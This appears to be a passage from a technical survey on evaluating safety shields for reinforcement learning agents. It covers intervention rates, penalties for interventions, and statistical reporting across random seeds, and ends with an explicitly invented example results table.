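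The experimenter also has to decide which policy controls the agent after the replayed action, as do designers of look-ahead shields. If the base policy continues, the replay estimates what would have happened without the shield. If a careful policy continues, the replay matches the definition of $risk(s,a)$ and tests whether the action made an accident unavoidable. The same block can look correct under the base policy but premature under a careful one that could still have avoided the accident. In a large simulator nobody knows the best careful policy, and using a mediocre substitute will make some safe actions look unsafe.

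Once the agent is on the ice, every action leads to the lava. Counting each action there as a missed hazard would count one mistake seven times, so it is better to count only the step at which the agent lost its last safe option. Like the shield of Wagener and colleagues, the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares an action with an alternative, in this case the safest one, so it would not intervene when all the options are equally bad.

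When the environment is random, one replay isn't enough. On the slippery floor, the forward move from (1, 2) ends in lava one time in ten, so a single replay would label the move safe 90% of the time. If 100 replays with fresh random numbers lead to 10 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is roughly 5% to 18%, which is barely enough to show that the risk exceeds a threshold of 5%. In small grids, the experimenter can skip the replays and use the software of Pranger and Könighofer, which computes the exact risk of every action in every state. Those risks can then be used to check a shield that works from images.

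### Why a falling rate can mislead

A falling intervention rate may mean that the agent has become safer, and there is some evidence for this. Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower rate often coincided with a higher reward in experiments with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. But the rate can also fall for other reasons.

The shield may have stopped detecting hazards. In the test with blue lava, a recogniser trained on orange lava might stop triggering interventions just as the agent starts dying. Replay labels would show a rising share of missed hazards. On a physical robot, an engineer can place a known hazard in front of the camera while the motors are off and check whether the shield still rejects a forward move.

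An agent that has stopped exploring also needs few interventions. If it turns on the spot in the corner of the lava room, the shield has nothing to correct. The success rate and the number of different cells the agent visits both reveal this.

The intervention rate can fall simply because the agent faces hazards less often. Suppose an agent proposes moving forward 70% of the time when it faces lava and never makes an unsafe proposal elsewhere. If it faces lava on 20% of its steps, an exact shield intervenes on 14% of steps. If a new route reduces that share to 2%, the rate drops to 1.4%, although the agent still proposes moving forward 70% of the time when it faces lava. To detect this, the experimenter can record a fixed set of images near hazards and present them to the policy at every evaluation. An agent with memory also needs the preceding frames.

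Finally, someone may have loosened the shield's threshold, or the shield may have become more accurate and made fewer false interventions. The table shows how to tell the explanations apart. Its two middle columns are measured on the fixed images.

| Reason for the fall | Unsafe proposals | Share of hazards missed | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent avoids hazards | Fall | Unchanged | Success stays the same or rises |
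| Shield stops detecting hazards | Unchanged | Rises | More violations in the true state |
| Agent stops exploring | Usually fall | Unchanged | Success and number of visited cells fall |
| Agent visits other states | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer steps near hazards |
| Shield becomes more accurate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fewer false interventions |

The choice of fallback action can also change the intervention rate. Krasowski and colleagues found that a shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones intervened much less often in their experiments than one that moved them to the nearest safe action. The nearest safe action lies on the edge of the allowed set, and they found that it often leads to a state with a smaller allowed set. A few unsafe proposals in a row could therefore leave the agent with very few allowed actions.

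### Training agents to need fewer interventions

Even a correct intervention can have drawbacks. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) mentions sudden braking that disturbs people and strains the hardware, and the time a robot needs to recover from a full stop.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the shield intervenes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why agents may keep proposing unsafe actions without this penalty. Their safeguard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which creates the tie between safe and unsafe proposals described in the section on learning. They call this tie action aliasing. Their penalty is the squared distance between the two actions, multiplied by a weight.

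The penalty was tested with two learning algorithms, TD3 and A2C, with seven training runs per setting. The table compares agents with no penalty to agents with a penalty weight of 2, the highest tested. The intervention counts appear to be averages per test episode.

| Task and algorithm | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
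| Quadrotor balancing, TD3 | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Energy management, TD3 | 17.2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Navigation, A2C | 56.9 | 100.0 | −19.5 | −56.1 |

The penalty helped with the quadrotor, where staying balanced is both safe and what the task requires. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best route runs close to danger. There the penalty made the agents worse at the task and increased the number of interventions. In the energy task, the penalty eliminated interventions but lowered the average return, though by less than one standard deviation. In another version, Markgraf and colleagues treated the safeguard as part of the policy and trained a separate critic on the penalties. With the same penalty weight, the energy agent averaged 11.7 interventions and a return of −12.6,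 which was higher than the return of the agent with no interventions.

The safeguard kept correcting unsafe actions in all these agents, so agents with more interventions did not necessarily have more accidents. The agents received measurements such as position and speed, not images.

Thumm and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the agent needed the shield, while a penalty of 0.1 taught it to avoid the shield above all else, and its performance dropped drastically. Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, got the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate with a constant penalty, but their two tasks were balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where staying safe also helps the agent succeed.

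Penalties can also make movement smoother. *Safety Filtering While Training* trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with five seeds. The full method filtered the training actions, penalised large corrections and started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe. When all agents were tested with the filter on, the full method's return was up to 7.3% higher than that of ordinary training without penalties, and its motor commands varied up to 75% less. Its return was only 2% higher than that of the best version of ordinary training that penalised violations. This agent also received the quadrotor's state directly.

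While the robot carries out an action, Thumm and colleagues' shield repeatedly checks whether the robot could still stop safely after the next moment. If not, the robot performs an emergency stop. Their new methods check the whole action before it starts. If the action might trigger an emergency stop, proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes, and proactive projection looks for a nearby target position that the robot can reach without a collision.

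Thumm and colleagues tested replacement and projection on a simulated robot arm working beside a person, with five seeds. The ordinary shielded agent triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. They report that both methods reduced the rate to around 0.25%, and that replacement didn't hurt performance while projection lowered it slightly. In Safety Gym, projection also worked well, but replacement was less effective because random sampling often failed to find an action that passed the safety check.

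The tenfold reduction applies only to emergency stops. The new methods also change the agent's actions, and each change counts as an intervention under the definition at the start of this section. The robot moves more smoothly, but the figures don't show that the agent proposes fewer unsafe actions. The arm's agent received the direction to its target and its distance from the person's head. In Safety Gym, the agent used simulated distance sensors, while the shield received the exact positions of the obstacles.

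### Detecting a mismatch between agent and shield

Stolz and colleagues used the intervention rate to check whether an agent and its shield are still compatible after the physical system changes. They trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, then varied its mass, braking force and acceleration force. The shield requires the distance to each obstacle to exceed the braking distance $mv^2/(2F_b)$, where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ the braking force.

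With a mass of 1, a braking force of 2 and a speed of 2, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If worn brakes halve the force, it needs a distance of 2, but a shield that uses the old value still lets it get as close as 1 before braking. As expected, vehicles with outdated shields collided mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, the updated shield also intervened more often, so in this case a higher intervention rate accompanied greater safety.

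Stolz and colleagues interpret a high intervention rate as a sign that the agent and the shield are misaligned and that the agent might need retraining, but their results give this only limited support. When the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, the intervention rate rose, but the reward and the share of runs that reached the goal stayed similar or improved. In most cases, the median reward was a more reliable sign of poor performance than the intervention rate, and they recommend combining several measures. They tested five trained policies for 100 episodes per setting, all with the vehicle's state as input.

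When the agent and the shield both work from images, a low intervention rate can hide a failure they share. Suppose both use an encoder that leaves out the movable block in the maze. The agent then proposes rolling the ball into the block, and the shield allows it. Because the shield doesn't intervene, the collision doesn't raise the intervention rate.

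## Reporting results across random seeds

Two agents trained with the same code, rewards and shield can behave very differently if their training seeds differ. One might comply with the safety rule in 95% of test episodes and the other in 70%. Since each compliance rate describes only one trained agent, an experimenter has to train several agents with different seeds to evaluate a training method, and report how much their compliance rates vary.

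### A trained agent counts once

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent it trains to an individual rat. Sending one rat through a maze 1,000 times reveals a lot about that rat but very little about the others. Likewise, testing one agent for 1,000 episodes reveals little about the next agent the same algorithm will train.

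Agents trained with different seeds differ because their networks start from different random weights and because each agent collects different data. A learned shield adds more variation, since its recogniser or world model also starts from random weights. If every agent uses the same trained recogniser, all the seeds share its mistakes, and the experiment tests only one shield, however many policies it includes.

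The right unit depends on the claim. An engineer who will deploy one particular agent, with all its networks frozen, should run as many episodes as possible with that agent. Someone who claims that a method produces safe agents needs many agents. With $n$ agents and $m$ episodes each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{seed}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{episode}}{nm},$$

where $\sigma^2_{seed}$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma^2_{episode}$ is the variance between episodes of the same agent. More episodes shrink only the second term.

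Suppose agents trained with a method have compliance rates that average 80% and typically differ from that average by 10 percentage points. With five agents and 100 episodes each, the measured average has a typical error of 4.8 points. Running 10,000 episodes per agent lowers this only to 4.5 points. With 50 agents and ten episodes each, the total is still 500 episodes, but the typical error falls to 2.2 points. However, training 50 agents takes ten times as much computation as training five.

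### Seeds, episodes and levels

Test levels are another source of variation. If the lava room's layout changes each episode, some layouts will be harder than others for every agent. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these sources separately in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid world in the style of MiniGrid. The agent had to pick up a red ball within 32 steps while seeing only the 5 × 5 cells in front of it. He trained an agent with memory and a smaller one without memory on 30 seeds each, then tested all 60 agents on the same 64 new maps. He repeated the tests three times, keeping the weights fixed and using new random numbers for the agents' choices.

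The table gives the variance components for the agent without memory. Each test episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Source of variation | Variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | More seeds |
| Map | 0.0911 | More maps |
| Some seeds finding some maps easier | 0.0184 | More seeds or maps |
| Chance in the test episodes | 0.1313 | More seeds, maps or repeats |

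The variance of the average is the sum of the variance components, each divided by its number of independent draws. For 30 seeds and 64 maps with one episode each, the seed term is 0.0032 ÷ 30 = 0.0001 and the map term is 0.0911 ÷ 64 = 0.0014. Maps account for almost 90% of the uncertainty about success on new maps. The typical error of the average is 4.0 percentage points. Doubling the seeds reduces it to 3.9 points, and doubling the maps reduces it to 2.9. With only 64 maps, adding seeds could never bring the estimate of this agent's success on new maps to within 5 points at 95% confidence.

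Two agents compared on a fixed set of maps face the same hard maps, so the map term cancels and adding seeds helps more than adding maps, but a claim about unseen maps needs many test maps. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that 21 seeds would measure the difference between his two agents to within 5 points on the fixed maps, but that a claim about new maps would need 178.

Pass-or-fail verdicts add further noise. Reveron-Fonseca also checked whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success passed a threshold at two checks in a row. When he repeated the tests with the same weights, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Safety verdicts have the same weakness. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of episodes has a 55% chance of completing 30 episodes without a violation, so two 30-episode tests of the same agent would give different verdicts about half the time.

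His study covers one task, one learning algorithm and very small networks, and the agents received symbols instead of pixels, so the variances won't carry over to a shielded agent that learns from images. The procedure will still work for such an agent, and re-testing saved agents takes little compute compared with training new ones.

### Spread, uncertainty and the typical agent

Suppose eight agents have safe success rates of 40, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 and 86%. Their mean is $\bar M = 72$. The standard deviation measures how much the agents differ:

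$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i - \bar M)^2} = 13.9.$$

The standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n} = 4.9$, estimates how far the mean would typically land from its true value if the experimenter repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. A 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of agents. For eight agents $t$ is 2.365, which gives an interval from 60 to 84%. Patterson and colleagues list values of 4.303 for three agents, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for 1,000. The formula assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

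As the number of trained agents grows, the standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero, while the standard deviation approaches the true spread across seeds. If a paper reports "72 ± 5" without naming the statistic, readers can't tell which of these the 5 is. If it is a standard error from ten seeds, the range covers the true mean only about two times in three.

| Statistic | Question | Eight agents |
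|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much do individual agents differ? | 13.9 points |
| Standard error | How precise is the estimated mean? | 4.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | Which true means are compatible with the results? | 60 to 84% |
| Tolerance interval | What range covers, say, 90% of all agents the method would produce? | Too few agents |
| Interquartile mean | How well does the middle half of the agents do? | 75% |

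A tolerance interval is often the most relevant range for safety because it describes individual agents rather than their average. It combines a confidence level with a share of agents to cover, such as 95% confidence that the range covers at least 90% of agents. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the range from the worst to the best observed agent meets this standard only with 46 or more agents. If only poor performance matters, 29 agents are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future agents will do no worse than the worst one observed.

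The bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming that results follow a bell curve. The experimenter draws eight results at random, with replacement, from the eight observed ones, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and then calculates their mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The bootstrap can't allow for outcomes that never occurred in the sample. If three agents all have zero violations, every resample does too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

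The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. In the example, it drops the agent with a rate of 40%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for summarising scores across many games, because one game with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean. Patterson and colleagues agree, but warn against using it across the seeds of a single task. Some of the DQN agents in their tests learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Discarding those agents hides a real defect of the algorithm, and on a safety measure the worst quarter contains the agents that matter most.

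### How many seeds are enough

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how results from five seeds can mislead. They compared two equally good algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. The first looked clearly better, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, a valid test produces a false positive in one of 20 comparisons of equal methods, on average. A paper that compares two equal methods on six independent tasks has a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

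Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. They drew small sets of runs and recalculated the scores. The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs for a reliable comparison. The interquartile mean needed fewer. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing confidence intervals by resampling runs within each game and then combining all the games. This gave good intervals with as few as ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. A typical shielding study has between one and six tasks, so it gains much less from combining them.

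Experiments need more seeds when failures are rare. In one environment tested by Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs went very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the algorithm looks better and more consistent than it is. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 for an accurate mean.

The highest recommended number of seeds comes from *Position* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues' paper on why benchmarks alone are weak evidence. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple environments about 334,000 times per pairing, treated the results as the truth, and checked how often bootstrap intervals from smaller samples contained it. They conclude that researchers need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment before they can trust the intervals. This requirement is strict because the intervals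 for all eight algorithms had to be correct at the same time. They also note in a graph caption that 50 seeds are enough when all environments count equally. A comparison of one shielded and one unshielded agent might need fewer.

Training with even 50 seeds is usually impractical for agents that learn from pixels. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of over 1,000 days on a graphics processor for five runs on each of about 50 Atari games, or roughly four days per run. At that rate, training a shielded and an unshielded agent on one game with 100 seeds each would take about 800 days. Jordan and colleagues therefore want researchers to supplement benchmarks with controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. For a shield, such an experiment could replay blocked actions or repaint the lava, neither of which requires training more policies.

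These numbers differ mainly because the questions differ. To detect a true difference $\delta$ between two methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% limit for false alarms, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

seeds per method, where $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two methods on the same seed. Reveron-Fonseca used this formula for his two agents. It gives 3 seeds for a difference of 20 percentage points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. For his pass-or-fail verdict, a difference of 10 points needs 93 seeds. A small pilot study can supply $V$, although the formula is somewhat optimistic when it recommends only a few seeds.

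Running enough seeds can show that a difference between agents is real, but it doesn't explain the difference. In Reveron-Fonseca's main experiment, the agent with memory won by 25 points, and its advantage held up on new seeds and maps. When he gave a larger agent without memory one extra input, the number of steps taken so far, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing how many steps had passed. A shielded agent's advantage may likewise come from information that the shield has and the unshielded agent lacks.

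### Using the same seeds for both methods

Experimenters often train the shielded and unshielded agents on the same list of seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. The variance of that difference is

$$V = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two methods and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results across seeds. If both standard deviations are 10 points and the results are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of 14 points. With a correlation of 0.6 it falls to 9 points, and the experimenter needs only 40% as many seeds. With a negative correlation, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

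Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared runs with and without a basic income in an economic simulator where a learning agent set taxes. Results from paired seeds had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison over 22 seeds, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Without pairing, the interval would have run from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

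Shielding experiments may benefit less from shared seeds. A shared seed gives both agents the same starting weights and can give them the same sequence of levels, but the agents start to collect different data the first time the shield overrides an action. In Reveron-Fonseca's results, the two kinds of agent had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so unrelated results would give differences with a standard deviation of 12 points. The interval he reports for the paired difference implies about the same value, so sharing training seeds seems to have made his comparison almost no more precise.

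When the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't change the variance, but it widens the interval if there are few seeds, so Sharma is only partly right that it has no downside in this case. With five seeds per method, the multiplier $t$ is 2.776 for a paired analysis and 2.306 for an unpaired one, which makes the paired interval 20% wider. Pairing is still a sensible default, as long as the experimenter reports the correlation. It doesn't help to find rare failures, because ten shared seeds still produce only ten shielded agents.

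### Nine safe agents and one unsafe one

A few random seeds often account for most safety violations. Suppose an experimenter trains ten shielded agents, each with a different seed, and tests each for 100 episodes. Nine agents have no violations, and the tenth has a violation in 30 episodes. Overall, 30 of 1,000 episodes contain a violation, or 3%.

| Summary | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
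| Share of all episodes, treated as independent | 3% | 2.1 to 4.3% |
| Mean over seeds, t-distribution | 3% | −3.8 to 9.8% |
| Mean over seeds, bootstrap | 3% | 0 to 9% |
| Share of seeds with any violation | 10% | 2 to 40% |
| Violation rate of the unsafe agent | 30% | 22 to 40% |

The first interval is far too narrow because it treats the 30 violations as independent, when they all came from one agent. Judging by the variation between seeds, the 1,000 episodes provide only about as much information as 32 independent ones. The t-distribution gives an interval that includes negative rates, which are impossible, because nine zeros and a 30 are far from normally distributed. The bootstrap avoids negative rates, but ten seeds is a small sample for it, and 35% of its resamples omit the unsafe agent.

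The interquartile mean and the median are both zero. Reporting either one alone would support the accurate claim that the typical agent has no violations, but it would leave out the experiment's most important result.

The intervals for shares in the table are Wilson intervals, which remain sensible for small samples and shares near zero. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ seeds or episodes, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

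$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With one unsafe seed in ten, this gives a range of 2 to 40% for the rate of unsafe seeds. The experiment shows that the method can produce an unsafe agent, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it does.

The 3% mean is the right figure for estimating the total number of accidents across a large fleet of trained agents, but none of the ten agents has a violation rate close to 3%. Someone who trains a single agent has roughly a 10% chance of getting one that breaks the rule in almost a third of its episodes.

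*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) reports failures across 50 seeds both as a share of episodes and as a share of seeds. In its traffic task, an agent controls the lights on a road and should avoid a sequence of light changes that permanently worsens congestion. DQN agents that received the last four observations triggered this sequence in 41.3% of the final test episodes, but only 24% of the seeds did so in most of their episodes, based on a running average over recent tests. The paper also plots each seed's final return as a dot, which reveals clusters that a mean and an error bar would hide.

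A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, shows the share of runs that score above each possible value. For violation rates, it would show that 10% of the agents in the example have a rate above 0, 10% have a rate above 20%, and none has a rate above 30%. The flat stretch between 0 and 20% indicates one very unsafe agent rather than several slightly unsafe ones.

### When no agent has a violation

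Zero violations don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each episode has a probability $p$ of containing a violation, and the episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper 95% bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.3%. This is a strong result for one frozen agent, provided it faces the same kinds of levels after the test.

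The same formula applies to seeds. Five agents with 200 clean episodes each also add up to 1,000 clean episodes, but the sample size for seeds is five, so the upper bound on the share of seeds that would show a violation in a 200-episode test is 45%.

| Agents trained, all clean | Upper 95% bound on the share of unsafe seeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
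| 100 | 3% |

Whether an agent tests as clean also depends on the length of the test. An agent that breaks the rule once in 200 episodes on average has a 61% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation. Researchers should therefore report the number of agents and the number of episodes, as in "no violations in 100 episodes for any of five agents".

Where the classical guarantee holds, it applies to every seed, so testing across seeds mainly checks for programming errors. For a shield that works from images, the number of seeds limits how much can be concluded from runs without safety violations.

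### Seeds in studies with image inputs

Few studies of safe learning from pixels use close to even the lowest recommended number of seeds. The table lists the number of training seeds used for some of their main safety results.

| Study | Seeds per method | Data behind the safety result | Summary | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Atari | 1 | About 10 million training steps | Single values | Total violations |
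| Hogewind and colleagues | 3 | Episodes in six tasks | Mean | Cost per episode |
| Tayal and Nambi | 3 | 200 test episodes per seed | Mean and standard deviation | Cost per episode, safe success rate |
| Hunt and colleagues | At least 4 | Training steps | Median | Unsafe actions |
| Han and colleagues | 5 | Training episodes | Percentage | Episodes with a forbidden move |
| He and colleagues | 5 | Training and test episodes | Mean and standard deviation | Violations |
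| Yang and colleagues | 5 | 600,000 training steps | Mean, rescaled | Violations |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 5 | Episodes in six tasks | Mean | Cost per episode |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Safety Gym | 5 | 1.5 million training frames | Mean and 95% interval | Total violations |

If a method fails badly on one seed in ten, an experiment with five seeds has a 59% chance of missing the failure. The chance is 73% with three seeds and 90% with one. The large reductions in average violations in these studies may well be real, since five seeds are often enough to detect a big effect. But five seeds are too few to show that every agent a method produces will be safe.

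A median over four or five runs can be zero even if one run had thousands of violations, so papers that report a median of zero should also report the result of each run. Studies of latent safety filters often count trials instead of seeds. For example, Nakamura and colleagues recorded no spills in 60 robot trials, but a filter trained from a new seed might behave differently.

### Three seeds against a single number

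Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three seeds in each of five environments and tested each agent for 200 episodes, but they give only a single figure per environment for SafeVLA, the method they compare it with. The table shows that figure next to ShieldVLA's mean and standard deviation. Success in the table means safe success.

| Environment | Success, ShieldVLA | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA |
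|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.30 ± 0.43 | 2.66 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.34 | 6.90 ± 0.43 | 14.6 |
| Household robot, navigation | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.59 | 1.44 ± 0.23 | 1.82 |
| Household robot, fetching | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.34 | 5.50 ± 0.58 | 8.98 |
| Robot arm | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.34 | 3.50 ± 0.74 | 13.4 |

Tayal and Nambi conclude that the advantage doesn't depend on the seed, because the standard deviations are small compared with the gaps. But they don't report the spread of SafeVLA's results. If each SafeVLA figure comes from one training run, and its runs vary as much as ShieldVLA's, a 95% interval for the difference extends about five standard deviations either way. The interval is this wide because three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. Under these assumptions, none of the five differences in success is distinguishable from zero on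 its own, but the differences in cost are for the wheeled robot, fetching and the robot arm.

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in all five environments, which is better evidence than the result from any one environment. If the methods were equally good and the environments independent, ShieldVLA would do better on a given measure in all five only about 3% of the time.

The standard deviations also combine differences between seeds with chance variation in the test episodes. With a success rate near 50%, chance alone gives a 200-episode test of one agent a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The reported standard deviations for success are 3 to 5 points, so agents trained with different seeds may hardly differ. Three seeds are too few to tell, since a standard deviation of 5 points from three results is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3 to 31. Re-testing the saved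 agents with new random numbers would help separate the two sources of variation, and training SafeVLA with the same three seeds would make the comparison fair.

### Checkpoints and failed runs

Training software regularly saves copies of the agent, called checkpoints, and the choice of which one to report can change the result as much as the choice of method. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari papers reported an agent's highest score during training, while others reported its final score. An algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, but when the researchers evaluated DER in the same generous way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's reported results.

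Safety results are just as easy to overstate. Suppose an agent violates a safety constraint in 3% of episodes throughout training, and the experimenter tests 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each. The probability that at least one checkpoint shows no violations is 62%. Reporting only that checkpoint would make the violation rate appear to be zero.

Taking the final checkpoint avoids this bias, but a single checkpoint can be unrepresentative if the policy is unstable. In Corazza and colleagues' other task, a simulated course of gene therapy, 39 of the 50 DQN agents with four observations went at least once from triggering a recovery in at least 90% of test episodes to triggering one in 20% or less. All of these drops happened within the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. An experimenter can instead choose a checkpoint on one set of levels and report its results on another. Reveron-Fonseca went further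 and left 64 maps unused until he had decided how to analyze the results.

The experimenter should also choose the seeds before training and keep every run. If a computer crashes, repeating the run with the same seed is fine. Reveron-Fonseca did this twice and kept the partial results. If the agent fails to learn, or drives into the lava in every episode, that is a result of the method and belongs in the table. Patterson and colleagues point out that animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because they know of genes that cause the problem. Researchers have no comparable reason to exclude a reinforcement learning agent.

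### A model results table

In this invented example, an experimenter trains ten agents with an image-based shield and ten without one, using seeds 1 to 10, which she chose in advance. She retrains the shield's recogniser for each seed. She reports results from each agent's final checkpoint, after one million steps, tested on the same 100 new layouts of the lava room. She counts violations using the simulator's true state and leaves the shield on during the test.

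| Seed | Episodes with a violation, shielded | Same, unshielded | Safe successes, shielded | Same, unshielded | Intervention rate | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 91 | 74 | 4% | |
| 2 | 0 | 24 | 88 | 70 | 5% | |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 93 | 81 | 3% | |
| 4 | 0 | 27 | 86 | 66 | 6% | |
| 5 | 0 | 18 | 90 | 77 | 4% | |
| 6 | 0 | 22 | 92 | 72 | 4% | |
| 7 | 30 | 25 | 58 | 69 | 1% | Worst seed for safety: recogniser misses lava near walls |
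| 8 | 0 | 20 | 89 | 75 | 5% | |
| 9 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 71 | 50% | Failed run, kept: agent stays in front of the lava |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 87 | 79 | 5% | |
| Mean | 3.0 | 20.8 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 8.7% | |
| Seeds with any violation | 1 of 10 (2 to 40%) | 10 of 10 (72 to 100%) | | | | Wilson 95% intervals |

The shielded agents had fewer violations on nine of the ten seeds and more on seed 7. Their safe success rate was 8 to 20 percentage points higher on eight seeds but much lower on seeds 7 and 9, so the mean advantage over all ten is only 4 points, with a paired 95% interval from −16 to 24. The interval is rough because the t-distribution fits such skewed differences poorly, and the individual rows are more informative.

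If the experimenter had excluded seeds 7 and 9 as outliers, the mean advantage would have been 15 points, with an interval from 12 to 19 and no violations. With both seeds in the table, readers can see that the shield usually works well, but that it failed once because the recogniser missed a hazard and once because the agent got stuck.
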